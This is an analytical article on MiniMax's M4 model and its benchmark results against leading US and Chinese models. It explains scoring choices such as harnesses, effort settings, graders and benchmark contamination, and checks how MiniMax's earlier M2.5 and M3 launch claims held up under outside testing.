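# MiniMax M4's benchmark results compared with leading US and Chinese AI models

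## What MiniMax M4 is and how models are scored

MiniMax M4 is a large language model that MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai, released on 3 December 2026. It takes in text and images and produces text. MiniMax aims it at long jobs such as software engineering that runs for hours, professional office work and operating a computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. MiniMax published benchmark scores with the model, and outside testers added their own within days.

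MiniMax was founded in late 2021. According to *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？*, a profile of the company by 范 (2026), it released its first text model in April 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It also develops speech, video and music models, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026. In the profile, which appeared in September, three months before M4, 范 judged that MiniMax's main attraction was price rather than the quality of its models.

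MiniMax says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. The model uses 66 billion of them to process each token. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes and that its maker charges for, about three quarters of an English word. M4's context window, the amount of material it can work with at once, is one million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages according to *MiniMax-M4*, the model's page at Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

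A window that long requires a lot of memory. As a model writes, it stores data on every earlier token, known as the KV cache, and consults that data for each new token. M4 does this in 68 "attention" layers, all using a method named MSA2, which looks up selected blocks of the cache instead of the whole. MiniMax says this cuts the cache per token to a quarter of what its previous method needed. A companion system then moves most of the cache from the scarce fast memory beside the chip to ordinary solid-state drives. The company also reports 4.48 times the previous throughput when the model reads a prompt and 8 times when it writes. Those two figures come from tests of the attention step alone, according to *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, so they do not mean that M4 as a whole is eight times faster.

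The savings help the finished M4 model run on Chinese chips with limited memory, namely Huawei's Ascend 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. But MiniMax did not complete the training on Chinese chips, as 每日经济新闻 points out.

### Access and the promised weights

People can use M4 in MiniMax Code, the company's own application, or through its API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The API costs $0.80 per million tokens read and $3.10 per million written. As of 6 December, MiniMax had not published the model's weights (its parameters), so people could not download it. The company plans to publish them after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to complete within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

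Some coverage already treats M4 as an open model. *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (有机大橘子, 2026), a review after two days of use, ranks it joint first among open models. Artificial Analysis, however, labels it "Proprietary". The label determines which models M4 is compared with, because the firm compares open models with others of similar size and proprietary models with others of similar price. M4 is currently in the class above $1 per million tokens, at about $1.38 on the firm's blend of three parts input to one part output. Once the weights are out, it should move to the class of open models above 150 billion parameters. A phrase like "above average" could then mean something different even if M4 itself hasn't changed.

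MiniMax's record suggests that it will release M4's weights. It also launched M4's predecessor, M3, before releasing the weights. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026), dated 8 June, called M3 the leading open-weights model "once the weights are released", which MiniMax expected to happen within about ten days. MiniMax did release them, and 范 reports that by September the Saudi company HUMAIN had released an Arabic-language model that it made by training M3 further. The terms of M4's release are harder to predict. MiniMax restricted commercial use when it released the weights of an earlier model, M2.7.

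Open weights would also let outside testers run M4 on their own machines and check whether the downloaded version scores as well as the hosted one. For now, Artificial Analysis lists MiniMax as the only provider, so outside testers send their questions to MiniMax's servers.

### Mixture-of-experts, and what size predicts

The gap between 2.74 trillion parameters and 66 billion comes from a design called mixture-of-experts. A conventional ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token, so the rest go unused for that token. The word "expert" is slightly misleading, because nobody assigns the networks subjects; how they divide the work is learned in training.

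M4 uses 2.4% of its parameters for each token, a smaller share than M2 or M3. M2 has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. It uses 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters per token, or about 4%. M3 uses 23 billion of roughly 428 billion, or about 5%, according to SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3*. M4 is more than six times as large as M3 but does less than three times as much computation per token.

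The number of active parameters largely determines how much computing each token takes. The total number determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may select any expert for any token. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, with 304 billion parameters, is a 167-gigabyte download (Willison, 2026). If MiniMax stored M4 equally compactly, the file would be about 1.5 terabytes, so few people will run it at home, even with open weights.

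Neither number is a reliable guide to how a model will score. In August 2026, a Qwen model from Alibaba with 27 billion parameters scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Willison compared it with two far larger models, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion, which each scored only one point higher. The DeepSeek model was over sixty times the size of the Qwen one. V4 Flash also ranked above the larger M3.

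MiniMax argues that a larger model can solve harder problems, and larger models generally retain more facts. But training can make up much of the difference, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a checker marks the results and the training strengthens whatever worked. For this stage, MiniMax used 20% as much compute as it did for M4's pre-training. It trained specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them. Many newer benchmarks have the same form as this training (a task, some tools, a checker), so it very likely raised M4's scores. IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) reports that Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, said on 5 December that a successor, M4.1, was already in development.

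### The models on the other side of the comparison

Testers and reviewers mostly set M4 beside seven models or families of models.

| Model | Maker | Weights, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | Closed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | Closed |
| Gemini 4 models | Google (US) | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open |
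| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba (China) | Closed |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (China) | Earlier GLM-5 models are open |

Anthropic appears twice because it sells two lines of models near the top of the market. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published when the model was released on 22 September, placed Opus 5.5 level with Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.2 is the successor to Fable 5.1. Google opened Argon, the most prominent Gemini 4 model, to developers and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google publishes its open models under a different name, Gemma.

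A model's country of origin doesn't reliably show whether its weights are open. Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen4-Max private but releases those of smaller Qwen models. On 4 December, TechNode reported that it had released Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The best Chinese model is therefore not necessarily the best open model, and M4 can be the best open model only once MiniMax publishes its weights.

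### How a benchmark score comes about

A score depends on the model and on five choices made by the tester: the tasks, the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the grader. The harness is the software that gives a model tools, runs its actions and returns the results to it. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Two testers who make different choices can publish different scores for the same model even if neither has made a mistake.

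In an invented example, a booking website shows the wrong finishing time for any appointment in progress when the clocks change overnight. The model receives a customer's complaint and has to fix the code. Twelve tests that the model never sees then check the fix. The same faulty calculation appears in three places: the booking page (covered by nine tests), the calendar export (two) and the reminder email (one).

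Suppose the first harness gives the model only the file behind the booking page and accepts a single answer. The model repairs that file perfectly but still fails, even at high effort, because it has no access to the other two files. The second harness provides a terminal, which lets the model search the whole codebase and run programs. At high effort, it finds all three faults and writes its own test to check. At low effort, it finds two and stops when the website's existing tests pass.

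| Harness | Effort | Hidden tests passed | Score if all must pass | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file, one answer | High | 9 of 12 | 0% | 75% |
| Terminal | High | 12 of 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Terminal | Low | 11 of 12 | 0% | 92% |

All three rows show the same model. In the last two columns, its low-effort run either fails completely or gets a nearly perfect score, depending on the grading rule.

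Effort matters enough that Artificial Analysis lists each setting as a separate entry. In July 2026 its *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* had Claude Opus 5 in the top two places, at "max" and "xhigh" effort. In September the firm's front page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, listed GPT-6 Astra both at low effort and with reasoning switched off. M4's default setting is "max", and IT之家 compares it with Kimi K3.1 Pro at that model's highest setting, so the comparison is fair. It is less informative about how either model would perform for a customer who lowers the effort to save time or money.

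A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted, because its output varies from run to run. Suppose that with the terminal and high effort it repairs the website six times in ten. A tester who averages over many attempts reports about 60%. One who allows three attempts and counts the best reports about 94%, since the chance of three failures in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. A tester who tries once reports either 0% or 100%. Using many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. With 100 independent tasks of this kind and one attempt at each, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points over a rival could easily be luck. Five attempts at each task would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

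The choice of tasks can change a score the most. Artificial Analysis reported in June 2026 that M3 scored 55 on its Intelligence Index, but in December IT之家 gave M3's score as 19. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had switched to harder benchmarks. Version 4.3 of the index, in September, replaced one test and upgraded another, and M4's score comes from version 5.0.2. Scores from different versions therefore cannot be compared, and the small Qwen model's 52 in August does not put it ahead of any model that Artificial Analysis tested in December.

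Hidden tests are easy to run and grade consistently, but they check only what their author thought of. If nobody had written the twelfth test, the low-effort repair would have passed even though the reminder e-mail was still wrong. No such test exists for a financial report or a web page, so a person or another language model with a marking scheme has to judge the result. Judges of either kind can disagree, and they can reward polish over accuracy. A company that tests its own model also chooses the grader, along with the other four settings.

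## The results MiniMax published at launch

MiniMax published scores for M4 on 30 benchmarks. M4 came first among open-weight models on 27 of them, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on the other three, according to 박정환's *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users that summarizes MiniMax's technical report. Closed models did much better than M4 on at least two of the benchmarks. The technical report has the full comparison table. The launch post shows the scores only as images, and the coverage reprints only a few of them.

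### The headline claim

MiniMax writes in its launch post for M4 that the model "stands at the intelligence frontier of both Chinese and open-source models" on most of the tasks the company observed. The tasks it lists are coding, domain knowledge, RSI, chip design, finance and business, design, and computer use.

A model can be "at the frontier" without leading it, so the sentence would still be true if M4 had tied with Kimi. It also covers only two groups of models, neither of which includes Claude, GPT or Gemini. MiniMax was bolder with M3, claiming in its launch post that the model had beaten GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a coding test. This time, IT之家 reports, MiniMax's Ryan Lee conceded a gap with Claude Opus 5.5 and would not promise that even M4.1 will beat it, only that the gap will keep shrinking. *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin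 (财新网), also says that M4 trails the top foreign closed models.

The count of 27 supports the claim about open models better than the claim about Chinese models. Qwen4-Max is a closed Chinese model, so M4 could lead every open model on a benchmark and still score below it.

Luck can't explain M4's 27 wins over Kimi on 30 benchmarks. If the two models were equally good and each benchmark were a coin toss, M4 would win 27 or more about once in 237,000 tries. But the choice of benchmarks could explain a lot. A company that ran 60 benchmarks against an equally good rival would win about 30, and could then publish 27 of its wins and three of its losses. There is no evidence that MiniMax did this, but it did choose which results to publish. Artificial Analysis, which chooses its own benchmarks, gave M4 and Kimi the same overall score. M4 is probably ahead on the kinds of task that MiniMax selected,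 and those tasks probably suit M4.

A count of wins also leaves out the margins. A lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of twenty.

### Coding and design

FrontierCode-AA 2.0 tests coding across all the files of a software project, so a model has to find the relevant code as well as change it. M4 scored 33.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48.8. Artificial Analysis also published 33% for M4, ahead of the three Chinese rivals that IT之家 lists, the best of which scored 28%. M4 therefore leads the best of those rivals by about 5 points and trails Fable 5.2 by about 16.

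The matching scores may come from a single measurement, in which case they don't independently confirm MiniMax's figure. 박정환 notes that third parties ran some of the benchmarks in MiniMax's table through the API, and the "AA" in this benchmark's name suggests that it was one of them. If it was, MiniMax could not have inflated its own score on this test, but nobody has repeated the result.

The gap is wider on SWE-Marathon, which, as its name suggests, tests long software-engineering jobs. M4 scored 44.0, or 60% of the 73.3 scored by a closed rival that the summary doesn't clearly identify. On FrontierCode-AA, M4 reached 68% of the closed model's score. MiniMax built M4 for long engineering jobs, so the SWE-Marathon score is the least flattering result in its table. The two results don't suggest that M4 catches up as jobs get longer, but two tests are too few to establish that it falls further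 behind.

On a third coding benchmark, Code Arena, MiniMax compares M4 with its rivals using two different kinds of score. Code Arena's users vote on which of two models built the better result from the same request, and the site turns the votes into ratings. MiniMax's table shows these ratings for the rivals but an automatic score, called AutoEval, for M4. The substitution is understandable, because a newly released model could hardly have collected many votes. But AutoEval only estimates what people would prefer, and if it rates features such as elaborate animation more highly than they do, M4's score will be too high. Human votes on M4 can show whether this is the case as they come in.

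MiniMax lists design as a separate strength, covering 3D modelling, games and video production. M4 produces only text, so it does all of this by writing code that a browser or another program renders. For *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), for example, the technology site ifanr (爱范儿) asked M4 for 3D scenes made purely from code, with no ready-made images or models. Good design results therefore partly reflect coding ability, and MiniMax's list counts some of the same ability twice.

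### Agentic work, RSI and chip design

MiniMax's main demonstration at launch was an agentic task, which a model carries out over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. M4 built a desktop web browser from an empty folder. It worked for 24 hours, made more than 4,000 tool calls and wrote about 120,000 lines of Rust, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026).

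A browser is a good test of persistence because its parts depend on one another. One part reads a page's HTML, another works out the layout from the CSS, others draw the graphics, and an engine runs the page's JavaScript. A mistake in the first part can break all the parts that depend on it, so M4 had to keep running the program, tracing faults and revising earlier code. But this is one run that the company chose to show. The number of lines doesn't show how many real websites the browser displays properly, and there may have been any number of failed attempts. A benchmark avoids both problems by fixing the tasks in advance and counting the failures.

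"RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could help build a better one, which would help build a better one still. Benchmarks can test only a small piece of that. In a typical task, a model gets a training script for a small language model and a fixed amount of computing time, and is scored on how far it reduces the small model's errors. In another, it might have to speed up code that runs on an AI chip. A high score means that the model is useful for AI research. Whether it speeds up the development of its own successors depends on much else, including how much computing power the company has to test its ideas. 第一财经's *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026), a news report from the morning after the launch, repeats the claim about RSI without giving a score.

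Chip design is similar to programming. Engineers describe a circuit in a specialised language such as Verilog, a simulator runs the description to check that the circuit works correctly, and other software estimates its speed, size and power use. For example, a model might have to design a queue that passes data between two parts of a chip with different clocks, and the simulator would check that no data is lost. 财新网 gives the heading in MiniMax's table as chip "ability", which could also include writing fast software for existing chips. MiniMax has a lot of experience with that, having adapted M4 to Huawei's and T-Head's hardware.

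### Expert knowledge and finance

财新网 names five groups of benchmarks in the table: agentic coding, scientific research and systems engineering, general agent abilities, chips, and finance and business. Most of these groups cover kinds of work. Older tests of expert knowledge use exam questions with one right answer, whereas a finance task is more likely to require the model to produce a forecast or report from a set of accounts.

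Such a report needs a judge, and for two of the finance benchmarks MiniMax used its own M3.1-Flash, a smaller model from the same family. This is the weakest known choice in the test settings. Two models from one company may have learned from overlapping data and may share habits of layout and phrasing, so M3.1-Flash could favour a report by M4 over an equally good one by Kimi. There is much less room for favouritism if most of the marks are for specific figures, such as a correct operating margin, than if they are for clear argument or sound judgement. MiniMax could easily address the objection by having another company's model mark the same reports again.

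The ranking among open models would not change without these results. M4 would still lead on at least 24 of the 30 benchmarks even if it had come second on both finance tests and on Code Arena under equal conditions.

### Images, video and computer use

Artificial Analysis lists text and images as M4's inputs, but MiniMax says the model also takes video. According to TrustList's *MiniMax M4 launch* (2026), a software directory entry, a vision encoder with 631 million parameters converts images into a form the main model can process.

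The main practical use for this is operating a computer. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a click or some typing, and the harness carries that out and sends the next screenshot. Some programs give other software a list of the buttons and menus on the screen, which makes the job easier. 爱范儿 had M4 edit photographs in Adobe's Lightroom Classic, which mostly doesn't provide such a list, so M4 had to find everything from the screenshots. After some fumbling, it found a way to apply a preset to the whole batch at once, and it finished in 16 minutes.

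OSWorld, the best-known benchmark for this skill, gives models tasks in ordinary desktop applications, and a script then checks the computer to see whether each task is done. MiniMax's table includes OSWorld, but the scores shown for M4 and Claude Fable 5.2 come from different sets of tasks. Fable's tasks may have been harder or easier, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the gap between the models. The mismatch doesn't affect M4's rank among open models, because Fable 5.2 isn't one.

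### Reduced cybersecurity abilities

According to TrustList, MiniMax says it reduced some cybersecurity abilities in the public version of M4 and will give a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions. This account is second-hand, but it fits the company's decision to finish safety evaluations before releasing the weights.

The reduction probably has little effect on the launch table, since none of the five benchmark groups covers cybersecurity. A later cyber score would overstate what ordinary customers can do with M4 if it came from the Cyber edition, and understate what MiniMax can build if it came from the public version. The downloadable version could differ from both. If MiniMax reduced the abilities by training, people who have the weights may be able to restore some of those abilities with further training. If it used a filter on its servers, the download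 won't include that filter.

### The training MiniMax credits

MiniMax attributes M4's results largely to reinforcement learning, on which it spent a fifth as much compute as on pre-training. In the same post, the company says reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30–40% of its total research and development compute, which covers more than these two stages. 有机大橘子 reports that MiniMax has not yet seen the gains level off and plans to increase reinforcement learning compute from a fifth to half of the pre-training amount.

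The algorithm is called CISPO, and MiniMax introduced it in 2025 with an earlier model, M1. In its published form, the model makes several attempts at each task, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successes have an advantage of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

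The model changes as it learns, so the attempts soon come from a slightly outdated version of it. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when the model wrote it. Very large ratios make training unstable. PPO, an older and widely used method, therefore ignores a token in a successful attempt once its ratio passes a limit, such as 1.2. CISPO instead caps the weight and keeps learning from the token.

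The difference matters most for rare tokens. For example, suppose that in a successful attempt the model wrote "wait", which had only a 2% chance, and this led it to correct a mistake. If early updates raise that chance to 6%, the ratio is 3. PPO would then stop learning from that token, whereas CISPO would continue with a capped weight. Success in a job with thousands of steps depends largely on noticing mistakes and turning back.

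Training on long jobs is also vulnerable to simpler technical failures. Each attempt needs a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where the model can run programs without doing damage. MiniMax says it operates sandboxes on a scale of millions, so some will always be failing. The company says it rebuilt its systems so that one failure no longer interrupts the training, which matters when a single attempt can take hours.

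This stage involves the 28 specialist models, which are trained separately and then merged. Training them separately lets each team use tasks and checkers suited to its own field, and prevents a change that helps with chip design from damaging the finance model. Developers can merge specialists by averaging their parameters or by training one model to imitate each specialist in its own domain. With either method, the merged model may be somewhat worse than each specialist in that specialist's field. The launch scores are useful partly because they are for the merged model that customers get.

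It is hard to determine how much of M4's improvement comes from any of this, because M4 is also far larger than M3 and uses a new attention method. 凤凰网科技 reports that MiniMax's founder, 闫俊杰 (Yan Junjie), said on 6 December that the whole company had turned to language models after M3's disappointing reception, and that it had rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year. With so many changes at once, comparing M3's scores with M4's can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. M4.1 may be a cleaner test if MiniMax keeps the size the same and mainly adds more reinforcement learning.

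## How MiniMax's earlier launch results held up

Outside testers have had months to check the scores MiniMax published for two earlier models, M2.5 (February 2026) and M3 (June 2026). M2.5's main coding score held up fairly well when others ran the same benchmark, but the model did worse on newer tasks of the same kind. M3's scores have since fallen a long way, mostly because the tests became harder.

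### M2.5 against Claude Opus 4.6

MiniMax released M2.5 on 12 February, according to mlabonne (2026). The company's main claim was a score of 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, just short of the 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model changes the project's code, and tests check whether the change works.

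Opus 4.6 was a strong rival in February. It had just taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the news site The Decoder. But Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, and M4's rival is Opus 5.5. Coming close to Opus 4.6 then doesn't show that MiniMax is close to Anthropic now.

A week after the launch, the SWE-bench team published its own run of the leading models, using the same simple harness and system prompt for all of them. M2.5 scored 75.8% and Opus 4.6 scored 75.6%, as Simon Willison (2026) reported on 19 February. The difference is a single task, so the near tie held up on this benchmark, although both models scored four to five points lower than in MiniMax's launch comparison. In its launch comparison, MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as the harness and replaced its default system prompt. M2.5 was also slightly ahead in MiniMax's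 tests with two other harnesses, Droid and OpenCode.

A weakness of SWE-benchVerified is that anyone can download its problems, including companies that train models. Another benchmark, SWE-rebench, regularly collects new problems from GitHub, where programmers share code, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. M2.5 was well behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-rebench in both the January results reported by AI-Radar and the February results in AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*.

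| Test | M2.5 | Opus 4.6 | M2.5's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, launch comparison | 80.2% | 80.8% | −0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax's run in Droid | 79.7% | 78.9% | +0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax's run in OpenCode | 76.1% | 75.9% | +0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench team's run | 75.8% | 75.6% | +0.2 |
| SWE-rebench, January (48 new tasks) | 39.6% | 51.7% | −12.1 |
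| SWE-rebench, February (57 new tasks) | 54.6% | 65.3% | −10.7 |

With so few tasks, the standard error on M2.5's score is about seven points in either month, so one gap of this size could be luck. Two gaps are harder to explain that way, although the two sets may share some tasks. M2.5 also fell behind other Chinese models. It beat Z.ai's GLM-5 by 3 points and DeepSeek V3.2 by 5 in the SWE-bench team's run, but on SWE-rebench's February tasks it trailed GLM-5 by about 8 points and DeepSeek V3.2 by about 6.

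AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* argues that drops like this strongly suggest that models saw the public problems in training. Training on Django's public code could also explain them, since it would raise a model's score on SWE-bench Verified even if the model never saw an answer. By Willison's count, Django and SymPy alone supply 306 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, whereas the February edition of SWE-rebench drew on 46 code repositories. Either way, the launch comparison made M2.5 look closer to Opus 4.6 than it was on unfamiliar code.

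MiniMax also published less flattering results. Its model card for M2.5 compares the model with Opus 4.6 on six other benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 leads on five. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Opus 4.6 scored 30.7 and M2.5 scored 19.4, lower than the score of its predecessor, M2.1. These results better predicted the wider outside tests. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) gave the model 42 on the index, and Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) lists Opus 4.6 at 53.

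Artificial Analysis also found a problem that the launch results didn't cover. When M2.5 couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining, up from 67% for M2.1. The rate fell to 16% for M3, which Artificial Analysis attributed to the model attempting only 31% of the questions.

### M3's launch scores

MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June with scores of 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software engineering, and 66.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands in a terminal. MiniMax's claim to have beaten GPT-5.5 was based on a 0.4-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro. The company's comparison listed GPT-5.5 at 58.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2% on that test, according to The AI Track's *MiniMax M3 Challenges GPT-5.5 With 1M Context and Open Weights*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than M3, at 64.3%.

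Even that lead may not have been measured under equal conditions. MiniMax's comparison lists Opus 4.7 at 79.3% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists the same score. MiniMax probably copied at least some of its rivals' scores from published tables, in which case the models ran in different harnesses. A change of harness can easily move a score by more than 0.4 points.

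M3's result on Terminal-Bench was much less favourable. The leaderboard has GPT-5.5 at 78.2% in one harness and 83.4% in another, 12 to 17 points above M3. The first outside results were closer to this than to the narrow win on SWE-Bench Pro. M3 scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in June. GPT-5.5 had about 60 and Opus 4.8, released days before M3, had 61, according to Artificial Analysis in late May. The index covers much besides coding, so it doesn't contradict the SWE-Bench Pro result, but it shows that the result was a poor guide to how M3 compared overall.

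Like M4, M3 launched with a long demonstration. The Decoder reported that M3 spent about 24 hours speeding up a piece of code for Nvidia chips, taking it from 7.6% to 71.3% of the hardware's peak speed. It found its best solution on attempt 145. M3 had a benchmark script, so it could measure each version and try again. On Terminal-Bench, the model's work has to pass all the final tests, but the model doesn't see them, so persistence helps less because it can't tell whether it has succeeded.

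### Why M3 scores so much lower now

M3 scores 19 on the current index. IT之家 reports that it also scores 2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and under 1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses tasks from scientific research. Artificial Analysis says it runs version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench with 66 tasks and three attempts at each. If version 4.1 is run the same way, M3 succeeded in about four of 198 attempts.

**Harder tests** explain most of the fall. The index scores of other models from spring 2026 fell by similar amounts as Artificial Analysis changed its benchmarks:

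| Index version | M3 | GPT-5.5 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use until mid-June 2026 | 55 | 60 | 54 |
| 4.1 (16 June) | 44 | 55 | 42 |
| 4.3 series (September and October) | 29 | 38 | 26 |

Between June and October, M3 lost 26 points, GPT-5.5 lost 22, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lost 28. The October figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5 (Xhigh)*.

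The June change hurt M3 more than the leading US models. M3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 each lost 11 points and MiMo lost 12, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost about 5. Artificial Analysis gave more weight to agentic tasks in the update. It also dropped IFBench, an instruction-following test on which M3 had scored 83%, because the best models had become too hard to tell apart on it. The older index had therefore made the Chinese open models look closer to the US leaders than they were on agentic work.

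M3 also quickly fell below the median for similar models. In late October, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 29, against a median of 19 for large open models. A month later, its score was 19 and the median was 23. The median probably rose because the comparison included fewer old models. When Raschka collected scores on 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models with Artificial Analysis pages had a total on version 5.0.

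Terminal-Bench has become harder still. Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on version 2.1 and 21.1% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, both times in Claude Code. GLM-5.2, an open model that outscored M3 on the index in July, scored only 5.1% on version 3.0. Artificial Analysis measured the newer Opus 5 at 89% on version 2.1 in July, but at 49.0% when it switched to version 4.0. The scores of these three rivals also fell a long way, though not quite as far as M3's.

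A rough calculation shows why a weaker model's score can fall much further than a stronger model's when tasks get harder. Suppose that each new task is like six old tasks in a row and that the model has to get all six right. A model that passes 89% of the old tasks would pass 0.89⁶, or 50%, of the new ones, which is close to Opus 5's result, while one that passes 66% would pass 0.66⁶, or 8%. Real tasks aren't built this way, but the calculation suggests that difficulty alone could take M3 from 66% to below 10%.

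**A different harness** could account for much of the remaining difference. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). That is about ten points above the model's lowest score on the public leaderboard. If M3 had scored 56.0% on Artificial Analysis's harness, ten points below its 66.0%, the same calculation would give 0.56⁶, or 3%, which is almost exactly what Artificial Analysis found.

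Ten points is a guess for M3, but MiniMax's notes on M2.5 show how a company's settings can help its own model. For an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, MiniMax gave every task eight processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and a two-hour limit. It also corrected the set-up of some tasks and retried any that ended in an empty response. These choices are reasonable, and some prevent failures unrelated to the model. Artificial Analysis instead keeps each task's original limits and stops the model after 500 steps. Still, the harness can't be the main cause, because no known harness effect is close to 64 points.

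**Training aimed at known benchmarks** is the hardest cause to test. Companies can train a model on a benchmark's actual problems, which in effect gives it the answers, or on many similar tasks, which also teaches it useful skills. M2.5's drop on SWE-rebench is consistent with either. MiniMax had trained M2.5 in more than 200,000 real-world coding environments, and for M3 it built a simulated user that it used in both training and evaluation.

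The index provides a partial check on M3, because Artificial Analysis gave private test sets more weight in September to prevent gaming. If M3 had depended on public benchmarks more than its rivals did, its score should have fallen further than theirs. M3 kept 66% of its version 4.1 score, compared with 69% for GPT-5.5 and 62% for MiMo. These results show no sign that MiniMax tailored M3 to public benchmarks more than other companies tailored their models, though all of them may have done so to some extent.

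This problem should affect M4's terminal scores less than it affected M2.5's result on SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis adopted Terminal-Bench 4.0 only in September and tested M4 on version 4.1, so MiniMax had much less time to prepare for these tasks. But the tasks are public, so this advantage will shrink for M4.1 and later models.

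## M4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

M4 scored 47 out of 100 on the Intelligence Index at maximum effort, in results that Artificial Analysis released on 5 December. M3 scored 19. MiniMax's previous best model, M3.1-Flash, scored 29, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax*. MiniMax used M3.1-Flash, a small model, to grade the reports M4 wrote for two finance benchmarks, so the grader was much weaker than M4.

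Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, with the same tasks and grading for every model, so its index avoids the mismatched comparisons in MiniMax's launch table. MiniMax also had no say in which benchmarks the index includes.

### How the index is built

The index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights for version 5.0:

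| Benchmark | Category | Weight | Tasks | Attempts at each | How answers are marked | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work | 15% | 91 | 1 | Marking scheme and head-to-head comparisons | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives completed | Yes |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | 100 | 5 | Language model with a marking scheme | No |
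| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | 132 | 3 | Tests and a language model | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | 66 | 3 | Tests | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Science | 15% | 70 | 3 | Tests | No |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Science | 10% | 40 | 5 | The benchmark's own grading server | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | General | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy (10%) and hallucination rate (5%) | Yes |
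| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | Language model compares with the correct answer | No |

M4's score comes from version 5.0.2 of the index. M4's page at Artificial Analysis lists the same nine benchmarks, except that Terminal-Bench has moved from 4.0 to 4.1 and FrontierCode 2.0 now has "AA" in its name. Changes this small are unlikely to have altered the weights, so the calculations below use them unchanged.

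Tool-use benchmarks make up 70% of the index, which suits M4 because MiniMax trained it for long agentic tasks. The index is mainly in English, so M4's strength in Chinese does not raise its score.

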